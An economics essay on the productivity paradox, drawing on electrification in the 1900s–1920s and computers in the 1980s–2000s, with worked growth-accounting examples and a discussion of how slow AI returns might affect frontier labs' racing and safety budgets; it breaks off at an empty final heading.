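# The computer productivity paradox and what it implies for AI investment races and safety spending

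## What the productivity paradox is, and why it matters for AI spending

The productivity paradox is heavy investment in a new technology with no visible rise in measured productivity. Economists also call it the Solow paradox, after the MIT economist Robert Solow, who wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had by then been buying computers for about two decades. But US productivity growth had slowed from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, according to Rogelberg's *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (2026).

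Solow made the remark in passing, in *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), his review of *Manufacturing Matters*. In that book, Stephen Cohen and John Zysman argued that the United States could not live by selling services and had to keep its factories competitive. Solow agreed with much of this but was annoyed by what he called a "cop-out". Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to exploit it, yet they also wrote that they did not need to show a break in the trend of productivity growth, since any break would depend on how effectively firms used the machines. Solow replied that they were embarrassed, like everyone else, because productivity growth had slowed everywhere during the supposed revolution, including in Japan. If American firms had merely used the machines badly, Japan, which was overtaking them, should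 have shown the gain.

Still, the answer Solow dismissed was more accurate than he acknowledged. How well firms use a technology, and how long they take to learn, became one of the main explanations for the delay in productivity gains from computers, and for the earlier, generation-long delay with electric power.

AI has revived the puzzle, which is still open in late 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that the companies that build AI models have grown extremely fast, while most firms use AI lightly or not at all and its effect on national productivity looks small so far. The companies building the models have to decide how much to spend, including on safety, before anyone knows how the gains will turn out. A long wait for returns might push them to race harder, and it might also leave safety work underfunded. Whether it does either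 depends on who is waiting and which measure has failed to rise.

### One factory, three measures

The methods handbook of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Office of Productivity and Technology contains the official American definitions of productivity. The example of a small factory shows how they fit together. Its 100 workers work a total of 200,000 hours a year. It has $20 million of machines, and its output is worth $10 million a year after subtracting the cost of materials, energy and outside services. The owner then buys $2 million of computers. Hours stay the same, and output rises to $10.5 million at constant prices.

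Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It has gone from $50 to $52.50, a rise of 5%. Capital deepening is growth in the amount of capital each worker uses, and that comes to 10%, since each hour of work now has $110 of equipment behind it where it had $100. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains, and finding it takes a short calculation. For a workforce whose mix of skills does not change,

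$$\text{labour productivity growth} \approx \text{TFP growth} + \omega_K \times \text{capital deepening}$$

where $\omega_K$ is capital's share of the value of output. Suppose that 30% of the factory's $10 million goes to the owners of its capital and 70% to its workers. In a competitive market a firm pays each input roughly what that input adds, so a 30% share implies that 10% more capital, with nothing else changed, would raise output by about 3%. The computers as mere extra equipment therefore explain 3 of the 5 points of growth. TFP growth is the other 2.

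Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they estimate it as a residual, the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of the inputs they can measure. Solow, who later remarked that computers were missing from the productivity statistics, developed much of this method in a 1957 paper. He interpreted the residual as technical change, but it also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale, and any errors in measuring inputs or output.

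The split between the two sources of growth matters when interpreting a productivity paradox. If the factory's output had risen by only 3%, labour productivity would still have grown, but all of the gain would have come from capital deepening, and the factory would be using its inputs no better than before. If output had not changed at all, the factory would have its own productivity paradox, because despite the computers on every desk, labour productivity would be flat and TFP would have fallen by 3%.

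### Why a useful technology can look useless for years

A general purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. A better drill bit makes drilling quicker and does little else, whereas cheap electric motors changed how factories could be designed.

Before a firm can benefit from a general purpose technology, it needs to make complementary investments by redesigning its work, training its people, putting its data in order and fitting software around the new tools. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that much of this investment is missing from the national accounts, because a firm that reorganises itself spends money on wages and gives up output but ends up with nothing that an accountant would list as an asset.

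Suppose the factory owner installs computers and output does not change because the staff spend part of the year learning the system and rearranging how orders flow through the building. If the new way of working is worth $500,000 to the owner, counting it as output would give growth of 5% and a TFP gain of 2%. Statisticians do not count it, so they record a TFP loss of 3%. In later years the new routines help produce goods that statisticians do count, but the routines are not recorded as an asset, so measured TFP grows faster than true TFP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve.

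Flat productivity figures do not prove that a gain is coming. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote, productivity growth had been slow for a decade, and they considered two explanations besides their own. One was that economists and engineers had overrated the new technology. The other was that statisticians were missing improvements in quality and the value of free digital goods, though Syverson had already found this error too small to account for the slowdown. During the dip, a technology that needs ten more years and one that will never raise productivity look much the same in the national accounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore look to the stock market. Where investors value a firm far above its recorded assets, part of the difference may be unrecorded complementary investment. This method works only to the extent that share prices are right, which is what people dispute in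 a boom.

### Whose returns?

"The return on AI" can mean three things. Adopter returns are the profit or productivity that firms gain by using AI. Developer returns are the revenue and profit of the companies that build and sell AI models. Investor returns are what shareholders and lenders earn on the money they put into AI. These returns need not move together, at least over a few years.

The simplest reason is that the money adopters spend on AI is revenue for developers. If a bank buys AI licences in January and then spends two years reorganising its back office around them, its return is poor until the reorganisation is finished, but the developer gets its money in January. Developer revenue can therefore climb steeply while adopters' returns are poor, as long as adopters keep renewing. If the bank loses patience and cancels, its poor return affects the developer's revenue late and perhaps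 suddenly. A developer can also double its sales and still lose money if the next model costs more to train than the sales bring in.

A firm that adopts a new technology can become more productive without becoming more profitable. In *The Three Faces of IT Value* (1994), Hitt and Brynjolfsson studied computer spending at 367 large firms between 1988 and 1992. They found that computers had raised productivity and created substantial value for consumers, but had not measurably improved business performance. They considered these findings consistent. For example, if one insurer can buy computers that cut the cost of handling a claim, so can its rivals, and competition lowers premiums until customers receive most of the gain. Each insurer still has to buy the computers, because otherwise it would have the old costs at the new prices. Only a firm with some protection from rivals, such as a patent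 or an advantage of scale, can keep the gain as profit. The same reasoning applies to AI, so an executive who reports no extra profit from it has not shown that it has no effect.

Investor returns depend on expectations. A share price rises when buyers come to expect larger profits, even if the company has none yet, and it can fall in a year of record sales if buyers had expected more. Lenders gain at most the interest, so they mostly care whether the borrower will survive. If investors pull back, a developer that pays for its chips by selling shares or borrowing may run into a financing constraint, even if its customers are content. A financing constraint is a limit on spending set by the cash a company has or can raise, not by which projects are worthwhile.

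### Two claims about racing and safety

In an investment race, fear of finishing behind rivals drives each company's spending, whereas in an ordinary boom companies spend heavily because demand is high. A company is racing if it would cut its budget on learning that its rivals were cutting theirs. The prize is the advantage that the first to finish gains over the others. The racers that matter most here are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that go into preventing harm from AI. It ranges from stopping a travel agency's chatbot from giving bad legal advice about cancellations to research on how people might lose control of a system more capable than they are. Customers notice the chatbot's mistakes, but hardly any will pay extra for the research.

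The racing claim is that weak near-term returns intensify competition, because companies are spending to secure their future position. If today's models earn little, most of a developer's value lies in what it would earn later as the leader, so falling behind threatens nearly everything it has. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) contains a version of the argument in which a slightly better chatbot captures a disproportionate share of users, so firms overinvest to stay ahead. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes two risks, that a company builds capacity nobody wants or that it builds too little and loses ground to competitors. A company that fears the second risk more will keep building through a bad year.

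Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows this motive in its purest form, building on economists' models of patent races. Several labs compete for a commercial prize, and their final payoff excludes what they earn from customers along the way. They still develop faster than they would under a common rule binding all of them. (Gan sets the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so the model is better evidence of how the motive works than of how strong it is.) A race can therefore run without near-term returns. But a model that leaves customers' payments out of the prize cannot show that lower payments make the race *faster*, which is what the racing claim needs. Poor sales might do that because a company loses less revenue when it moves chips from serving customers to research. They might equally leave the company with less money for chips.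 The racing claim depends on which effect is larger.

One argument is that weak returns shrink safety budgets, because safety work earns little revenue. When money is short, managers protect whatever will bring in sales soon, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that careful safety work may take years to pay off. Once one company cuts its safety budget, its rivals feel pressure to do the same, and all of them end up spending less on safety than they would like.

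AI developers may underspend on safety even in good times. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that rents one AI model to several competing firms. Safety training makes the AI model more valuable to each firm, but the provider bargains over its fees and recovers only part of that value, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The analysis covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risk, where a developer would presumably recover even less. It also doesn't cover a slump, and the safety-budget claim holds only if a shortage of money widens the existing shortfall in safety spending.

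According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a race between AI developers can lead to too much safety research as well as too little, depending on how its returns compare with those of other research. If safety work also makes a product good enough to sell, a developer short of revenue has a reason to keep paying for it.

Both claims can be true of the same company. In Gan's baseline, a racing lab puts 50% of its chips into research to make models more capable and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. Suppose customers pay less than the lab had hoped, and its managers respond by moving to 60% for research, 3% for safety and 37% for customers. Disappointing sales have then led the lab both to race harder and to give safety a smaller share. A different lab that couldn't raise money might have to cut research and safety together, in which case the safety-budget claim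 would hold and the racing claim would fail. A smaller share for safety can also still mean more chips. If the first lab doubled its stock of chips over the same year, 3% of the new total would be more than 5% of the old one.

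## Why electricity took forty years to raise factory productivity

The economic historian Paul David did most to make electric power the standard example of a useful technology that took decades to show up in productivity figures. His 1989 paper *Computer and Dynamo*, written two years after Solow's remark about computers, observed that people in 1900 might have said the same of dynamos (electric generators), which were visible "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, and factories probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, but productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s.

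Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the engineering history from trade journals and the minutes of technical societies. The way power travelled from the factory wall to each machine mattered most, while the way the factory generated it mattered much less.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel "line shafts", about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order in which work moved between them. The whole network turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and a fault in one shaft could stop an entire room. According to estimates from the time, turning the shafting alone took between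 a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

The earliest electric factories kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and another drove 500, with current from a dam upriver. The mill no longer needed its power source next door, and small workshops elsewhere could buy a little electricity for less than the cost of running a small steam engine. Large factories had less reason to switch, because big steam engines were fairly efficient and large amounts of current were expensive or unavailable. A motor turning the old shafts also left the friction, the belts and the rows of machines unchanged.

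In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to "group drive", in which each department had its own motor and its own short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady ran 43 motors on about a mile of shafting. An idle department could shut down, and a breakdown stopped one department instead of the whole building. Insurers often cut premiums, because fire could no longer spread through the belt holes in the floors. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so even a 25% saving cut the total cost by less than 1%. The machines in each group still stood along a shaft.

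"Unit drive" put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts altogether. Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant without doubling back. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and, according to David and Wright (1999) in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, single-storey. Manufacturers often reported getting 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers, according to a 1901 summary by the engineer F. B. Crocker. Firms that were pleased with their motors were probably the most likely to report. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of the old system.

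Engineers knew by 1901 where the large gain lay, but unit drive took about twenty more years to become the usual method. Devine gives several reasons. One was the cost of motors. A motor driving a group of machines had to handle only their average load, while a motor on a single machine had to handle that machine's peak, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Another was that toolmakers in 1901 still built machines for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Finally, the cheapest and simplest motors, which ran on alternating current, could not easily change speed, and many machine shops needed variable speeds until they bought more specialised tools.

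Another factor was the supply of power. In 1909 factories generated 64% of the electricity for their own motors. By 1919 they were buying 57% of it, because steam turbines and larger networks had made the utilities' power cheaper. David and Wright say electrification gained momentum after 1914–1917, when the utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms.

Many manufacturers also didn't know how to use the new equipment. Switching to unit drive did not raise output by itself, since someone had to design a new factory layout. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to factories and doing the engineering and installation for free, which suggests that this knowledge was scarce.

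The most persistent obstacle was that old factories still worked. Suppose an existing mill spends $1.00 a yard on wages, power and materials to make cloth. A new single-storey mill would spend 80 cents, plus 30 cents to pay off the building. Someone with no mill would choose the new design, because a new mill of the old design would cost about as much to build and more to run. But the owner of the old mill has already paid for it, and should keep it running until it wears out or cloth sells for less than $1.00 a yard. David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to this calculation, which is sensible for each owner but holds back average productivity for decades. Factory construction boomed in the 1920s, and owners could then design new plants around the electric motor.

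### What happened in the 1920s

By Devine's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, gives 5% for 1899 and 11% for 1904, and says the share passed half in the 1920s, slightly later than in Devine's figures.

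Devine's indexes of output, hours and capital, taken from the economist John Kendrick, show how abruptly manufacturing changed. The last row of the table uses the TFP formula from the small-factory example, again with a 30% share for capital.

| US manufacturing | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +41% | +64% |
| Hours worked | +25% | −5% |
| Capital | +71% | +8% |
| TFP growth per year | about 0.2% | about 5.1% |

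Manufacturers increased output in the earlier decade almost entirely by adding workers and equipment, but in the later decade they increased it even more while adding hardly any of either. David and Wright, who also allow for purchased energy, find that annual TFP growth rose by about 5.1 percentage points between the two decades.

David's evidence that electricity contributed to the TFP surge comes from comparing industries. He separated the motors that supplied a factory's power from the "secondary" motors that drove tools on the factory floor, which are a rough measure of unit drive. The surge was strongly associated with the spread of secondary motors. David and Wright add that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect from a cause common to all of manufacturing. The exception, transportation equipment, had already had an exceptional decade. Capital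 per unit of output fell in all but two of 17 industry groups, after rising in every one of them between 1899 and 1909. This is what one would expect if firms were scrapping shafts and pushing more work through the same buildings, since merely buying more machines would have raised capital per unit of output.

There is also a purely arithmetical reason to expect the surge late. Let $s$ be the share of production that uses a new technology and $g$ the fraction by which the technology cuts costs. Average cost is then $1-gs$ times what it was, productivity is the inverse of that, and

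$$\text{TFP growth} = \frac{g}{1-gs}\cdot\frac{ds}{dt}$$

If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, $ds/dt$ is largest when half of production has switched. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because the divisor is still shrinking. With a 30% cost saving, the peak comes at about 54% adoption, and at 5% adoption productivity grows only about a sixth as fast as at the peak. David makes the general point that the largest effect comes after the halfway mark, and notes that the 1920s fit this pattern. This delay would occur even if every factory gained the full amount on the day it switched.

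### How much of the surge was electricity?

Electrification probably did not account for most of the growth in manufacturing total factor productivity (TFP) from 1919 to 1929. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that growth-accounting work by David in 1990 and by Bakker and colleagues in 2019 attributes between a quarter and a half of that growth to electrification.

The main rival explanation is expensive labour. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright accept this as a second cause, largely independent of electricity, and argue that the two reinforced each other. British factories also electrified, and had roughly caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6%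 a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, and capital per unit of output fell there too. The change was similar to the American one but far smaller. David and Wright attribute part of the gap to American managers' experience with high wages and to the spread of high schools, though Britain's overvalued currency and lost export markets make the comparison rough.

Evidence from individual factories points to a modest effect. Damron followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. He compared each mill with itself before and after electrification, so the results can't be explained by better-run mills electrifying first. Electrifying raised labour productivity by 10% and TFP by 9%, relative to mills that did not switch. Extra machinery and power explained little of this, and the mills did not move to better cloth or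 add night shifts, which leaves reorganisation as the most likely explanation. Mills that ran wholly on electricity also did much better than those that kept some steam or water power, though this comparison doesn't correct for which mills chose to convert fully.

A 9% gain is substantial for a mill owner. But manufacturing TFP rose 76% in the 1920s, on the Kendrick estimates that David and Wright use, and one-off gains of 9% could explain only a small part of that even if every factory had switched within the decade. Cotton spinning may have had less to gain than, say, car assembly, and Damron's before-and-after method leaves out improvements that reached all mills at once. Still, his result fits the lower end of the quarter-to-half range better than the upper end.

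Economists also dispute whether electricity was a general purpose technology at all. If it prompted inventions across the economy, later patents in many fields should cite electrical ones. Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, tested this on patents that belonged to publicly traded companies in the 1920s and rejected the hypothesis. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) replies that patents are the wrong tool for studying effects on productivity. It uses Swedish industrial data and finds that electrification clearly raised energy productivity, a narrower measure than overall productivity, in the broad branches of industry that put electricity to several uses. Petralia (2018) points out that patent indicators do not fully capture information technology either, and concludes that either no technology meets the textbook criteria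 or the indicators are unsuitable. I find the second more likely than a strict reader of the theory would, but David's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a factory owner can gain from rearranging machines without patenting anything.

Sceptics have also objected that computers spread much faster than electric motors, so the older episode is a poor guide to the newer one. David concedes that electric power took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory drive, while computers made the same climb within business equipment in about 18. But the computer figures include improvements in quality and the motor figures don't. He thinks secondary motors are the better match. Their share of factory power grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914. Computers' share of equipment services grew at a similar rate, 26.4% a year, between 1979 and 1997.

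The economist Jack Triplett objected that computing had become cheaper far faster than electricity ever did. David answered with estimates that the price of computer services fell 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, against 7.0% a year for electric power between 1899 and 1948. He admitted that these periods are oddly matched. When he compared the two technologies at the same age, the price of electricity fell only 1.3% a year in the equivalent decade, 1892 to 1902, though the decline sped up afterwards. So Triplett had a point about the early years. David's better reply is that price was never the main constraint, because the pace depended on how hard it was to change everything around the machine. He also cautioned that the dynamo shows only that it was too early in 1990 to give up on computers, not that a surge had to come. People who cite him often forget this limit.

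### Whose delay was it?

Part of the forty-year delay occurred because the technology wasn't ready. By David's dating, the main components of a universal electricity supply were not in place until around 1902 or 1903, and cheap purchased power and suitable machine tools came later still. Distance also mattered. Damron finds that factories in North Carolina were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, but that being 30 to 70 kilometres away gave no advantage.

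Other delays came from factory owners. Cotton mills that ran on water switched to electricity less readily than those that ran on steam, which is consistent with owners keeping equipment they had already paid for. Factories owned by corporations electrified more often than those owned by individuals or partnerships, mainly because corporations had more capital.

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) offers the best evidence on how much each cause contributed to the delay. It compares industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, in American counties near and far from hydroelectric plants, from 1890 to 1940. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity in the power-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. By 1920 the productivity gap between the two groups of industries had widened by about 10% more in these places than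 elsewhere. Factories there also changed their equipment and their mix of workers within about ten years. When the paper ignores location and compares only industries, the familiar long lag reappears.

This attributes much of the delay to the supply of cheap power rather than to its users. It doesn't overturn David's account, because Fiszbein and colleagues measure output per worker, and part of their gain came from capital deepening, whereas the surge of the 1920s was in TFP. But it does mean that reorganising a factory need not take a generation. Britain's experience also supports this. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories caught up within the decade because they could copy layouts that Americans had spent years working out. Before about 1903 the technology was not ready, and after about 1917 the main remaining delay was the replacement of old buildings.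 Between those dates, a factory's wait depended heavily on its location, and some factories near dams were pulling ahead two decades before national productivity figures rose.

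## When computers paid off, for whom, and why the gain faded

Computers spread through American business at least as fast as electric motors had spread through factories, yet in the early 1990s economists still could not show that they had paid for themselves. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) reviewed the first attempts. Loveman followed 60 business units over five years and estimated that their computers had added roughly nothing to output. Morrison and Berndt estimated that, across American manufacturing, an extra dollar spent on information technology (IT) brought in about 80 cents. Strassmann compared 38 service companies and found no connection between computer spending and return on investment. In an older study of 138 medical supply wholesalers, Cron and Sobol found that the heaviest computer users were either very good or very bad performers,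 so an average across firms like these could easily come out near zero.

### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson grouped the proposed explanations for these results into four, one of which was mismeasurement. Cash machines let a bank's customers withdraw money at midnight, but customers then write fewer cheques, so a statistician who counts cheques records a fall in the bank's output. If a shirt maker uses computers to offer more colours and sizes, each shirt costs more to make, and the higher price looks like inflation. Baily and Gordon's corrections to some of the official methods for finance, insurance and real estate added 2.3% a year to that sector's productivity growth between 1973 and 1987. Brynjolfsson thought mismeasurement might explain most of the gap between the expected and documented benefits of computers. But an error that stays the same size lowers the measured level of output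 without slowing its growth, so mismeasurement could explain a slowdown only if the errors were getting worse.

Another explanation was that the gains from IT took years to arrive. Executives in one survey expected IT to take as long as five years to pay off, and Brynjolfsson's earlier work had found that its strongest effects on how firms organised themselves came after two to three years. This explanation was hopeful, because managers who knowingly accept lean years must expect later gains large enough to make up for them.

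A gloomier possibility was that computers redistributed profits between firms. A firm that uses computers to find its rivals' best customers earns more, but its rivals earn less and the country produces no more than before. If this were the main use of computers, studies of single firms would find good returns while national figures showed no gain.

The last explanation was mismanagement, which meant that computers did not pay off even for the firms that bought them. Managers might buy systems that made their own jobs easier, or keep habits that no longer suited the technology. "Get all the information you can before deciding" was a good rule in 1960, when information was scarce, but it was likely to paralyze managers once every desk had a terminal.

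### Too small to matter

In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, Oliner and Sichel (1994) asked how much growth anyone should have expected from computers, a question that came before all four. They used the same growth accounting as the small-factory example, multiplying computers' share of income by the growth of the computer stock.

Computers' share of income can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated from what a computer had to earn. A business computer worth $1,000 lost about $243 of its value in a year as faster and cheaper models appeared. Its owner could have earned about $123 by buying other equipment instead, so the computer had to bring in about $366 a year to be worth having. Applying that rate to all the computers in American business and dividing by business output gives computers an average share of 0.6% of income between 1970 and 1992.

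| US private business outside farming | 1970–79 | 1980–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers' share of income | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Growth of the computer stock per year | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| Computers' contribution to growth, in points per year | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Total output growth per year | 3.42% | 2.27% |

Oliner and Sichel calculated the contributions year by year and then averaged them, so they differ slightly from the product of the rows above them. Over the whole period computers added 0.16 of a percentage point a year to growth, while the productivity slowdown of the early 1970s had taken away about one and a half points. The stock of computers grew by more than a quarter every year, but it started from almost nothing, and in 1993 computers still made up only 2% of the value of business equipment and buildings. That share was too small for them to add much to growth, even though Solow saw them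 everywhere.

The calculation assumes computers earned an ordinary return, so Oliner and Sichel also tried higher ones. An early estimate by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, from 367 large firms, put the return before depreciation at 81% a year, with a margin of error from about 40% to 120%. Using 81% raised computers' contribution to growth to 0.35 of a percentage point in 1987–91. Counting software and computer staff as well as hardware, at ordinary returns, gave 0.40 of a point for 1987–93. These are useful amounts, but neither would have offset much of the slowdown.

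This explained part of the paradox. Computers could be making individual firms much more productive, but their share was too small for the gains to show in national figures. David objected that this did not explain why productivity growth had collapsed in the first place. By his figures, TFP grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

The small-share argument was also a poor guide to the future. Oliner and Sichel projected that computing would contribute 0.27 to 0.56 percentage points to growth in 2003 if it kept earning ordinary returns, and about one point only if returns rose sharply. But growth accountants, including Oliner and Sichel, estimated that the contribution had already reached 1.0 to 1.1 points by the second half of the 1990s. Computer prices had kept falling, and firms' real investment in computers more than quadrupled in the roughly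 five years after 1995.

### What happened inside firms

Growth accounting assumes a return on computers, so measuring the actual return meant studying the firms that bought them. Company accounts also avoid some of the measurement problem. If customers pay more for quick delivery or a wider choice, the seller's revenue includes the extra payment, even where the national price index treats it as inflation.

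In *Beyond Computation*, a survey from around 2000, Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe how the findings changed once larger samples became available. Studies of more than 300 large firms between 1988 and 1992 generally found that a dollar of computers added over 60 cents a year to output and cost about 42 cents a year to own. This comparison could overstate the benefit of computers, since well-run firms might simply buy more of them. Doms, Dunne and Troske found that factories with more advanced machinery were more productive, but that they had commonly been more productive before installing it.

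A better test compares each firm with itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, did this for 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. They first calculated each firm's TFP growth as if computers did not exist, and then measured how closely that growth followed the growth in its computers:

$$\text{TFP growth without computers} = \beta \times \text{growth of the firm's computers} + \text{other influences}$$

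Computers accounted for about 1% of these firms' costs, so a $\beta$ of about 0.01 means that computers earn what they cost, and a larger $\beta$ means that they earn more. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured changes over one year, computers earned about a normal return. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. A firm that added 10% to its computers would raise its output by about 0.1% on the one-year estimate and by up to 0.5% on the longer one.

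The usual explanation for the delay is that firms needed several years to reorganise around the machines. Random errors in the computer figures would also produce some of the same pattern, because they can swamp one year's real change but matter much less over seven. A 2000 draft of the paper checked for this using outside predictors of computer buying, such as bond yields and how far a firm had already moved from mainframes to networked PCs. With this method, the one-year to three-year estimates came out higher, while those for longer windows stayed about the same. Some of the apparent delay was therefore probably noise or an effect of the business cycle. However, the draft found no such rise over time for research and development spending, which should suffer from many of the same problems. The sample also contained few banks and insurers, which were among the heaviest users of computers.

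MacroMed, Brynjolfsson and Hitt's name for a manufacturer of medical products, shows what can happen in the years before an investment in computers pays off. The company bought computer-controlled machinery to make a greater variety of products. It also abolished piece rates and let workers schedule the machines. The results disappointed because the workers kept running the new equipment the way they had run the old. One explained that the key to productivity was never to stop a machine to change products. That had been good advice for decades, but it defeated the purpose of the new machinery. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a hand-picked young staff. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

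Any competitor could buy the machines, but working out how to use them was the expensive part. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for the same pattern in a survey of about 400 large firms. Firms that used more computers tended to give ordinary workers broader jobs, make decisions lower in the hierarchy, use self-managing teams and employ more skilled staff. Firms in the top half for both computers and decentralisation were on average 5% more productive than firms in the top half for only one. This is also a plausible explanation for the puzzle of the medical wholesalers. A firm that computerised without reorganising could lose money on the same equipment that was profitable for its competitor, because partial changes clash with the old practices the firm keeps.

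Reorganising did not always take long. Baxter, a hospital supplier, spent about $30 million on a system that let hospitals order electronically. Baxter originally wanted to save the $25 to $35 it cost to write out each purchase order by hand. Once it could see what each hospital had in stock, it began designing the hospitals' stockrooms and refilling them automatically. The system saved $10 million to $15 million a year and cost about $3 million a year to run, so it paid for itself in roughly three to four years.

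Share prices suggest that the unrecorded part of such projects was large. *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments* (Brynjolfsson and Yang) found, in eight years of data on more than 1,000 American firms, that an extra dollar of computers went with up to ten dollars of extra stock-market value, compared with about one for a dollar of ordinary capital. Investors probably did not think a $1,000 computer was worth $10,000, so most of the extra probably reflects complementary investment. *Intangible Assets* (Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang, 1998) supports this interpretation, because it found that market value rose disproportionately at firms that combined computers with the kind of organisation just described. The data behind the early estimates end in 1994, before the boom in technology shares, but firms with many computers may have been valuable for reasons that none of these studies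 recorded, such as a strong brand or a good chief executive.

All of this evidence comes from America, where computers, management habits and the business climate changed together. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) uses evidence from Europe to separate them. Europe did not share in the American productivity acceleration after 1995, although its firms could buy the same computers. American-owned firms operating in Europe got more out of their IT than other multinationals there did, particularly in the industries that had led the acceleration in America. More tellingly, when an American multinational bought a European establishment, the establishment's IT became more productive. According to an earlier version of the study, British establishments that looked identical beforehand showed no such improvement when a multinational from another country bought them.

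Most of the American advantage came from tougher "people management", meaning how firms hire, promote, reward and dismiss staff, according to a survey of management practices. This comes close to confirming the mismanagement explanation, though in a different form from the one economists had in mind around 1990. Computers were not a waste, but firms differed greatly in how well they used them. The takeover evidence also makes it hard to argue that good firms merely happened to buy computers, although American buyers may have chosen targets with hidden potential.

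Firm data already showed gains between 1987 and 1994, while David reports that total factor productivity in American business grew by 0.11% a year from 1988 to 1996. Firms that reorganised early therefore benefited before the gains appeared in the national statistics. The average firm had to wait, and if it judged its computers on one year's results, it would have found that they had just about covered their costs.

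### The surge of 1995 to 2004

Output per hour in American business grew by about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, roughly twice as fast as in the previous two decades, according to *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013).

Growth accountants try to separate the ways computers can raise that number. Computer makers became far more efficient and produced much more computing power per worker, which counts as TFP growth in the computer industry. Other firms bought the cheaper machines, which counts as capital deepening. Firms might also use the machines to reorganise and get more from all their inputs. This would appear as TFP growth outside the computer industry, combined with growth from every other cause.

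The Chicago Fed (2003) reported estimates by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers for 1995–2002. After allowing for the business cycle, labour productivity grew 1.73 points a year faster than in 1973–95. Workers having more computers, software and communications equipment explained 0.40 of a point, greater efficiency in making computers 0.13, and ordinary equipment 0.11. The remaining 1.1 points or so, most of the acceleration, was TFP growth outside the computer industry. Whether one credits computers with much of that or none of it depends on whether one believes they raised productivity by leading firms to reorganise. In 2000, Oliner and Sichel had credited the making and using of IT with about two-thirds of an acceleration of roughly one point. By the Council's figures, IT's identifiable share was under a third, partly because the acceleration was larger.

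The split of measured productivity growth between computer makers and users depends partly on how statisticians measure computer prices. In their survey, Brynjolfsson and Hitt give the example of an insurer that spends the same amount on IT every year while computer prices halve over two years. Statisticians record that the insurer now uses twice as much computing. Unless its output rises to match, its measured productivity falls, and the gain is credited to the computer maker. If statisticians assumed that prices had fallen less, they would attribute less productivity growth to the maker and more to the insurer, but the total for the economy would not change.

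The productivity surge settled part of the argument from the early 1990s. Redistribution between firms cannot be the full explanation, since the country as a whole was producing more per hour. Neither can mismeasurement, because official productivity growth accelerated while statisticians still had no good way to value convenience or variety. Both remain partial explanations. For instance, the firm-level gains that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found must include some sales taken from competitors, because company accounts do not separate those from sales that are new to the economy.

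### How narrow was the gain?

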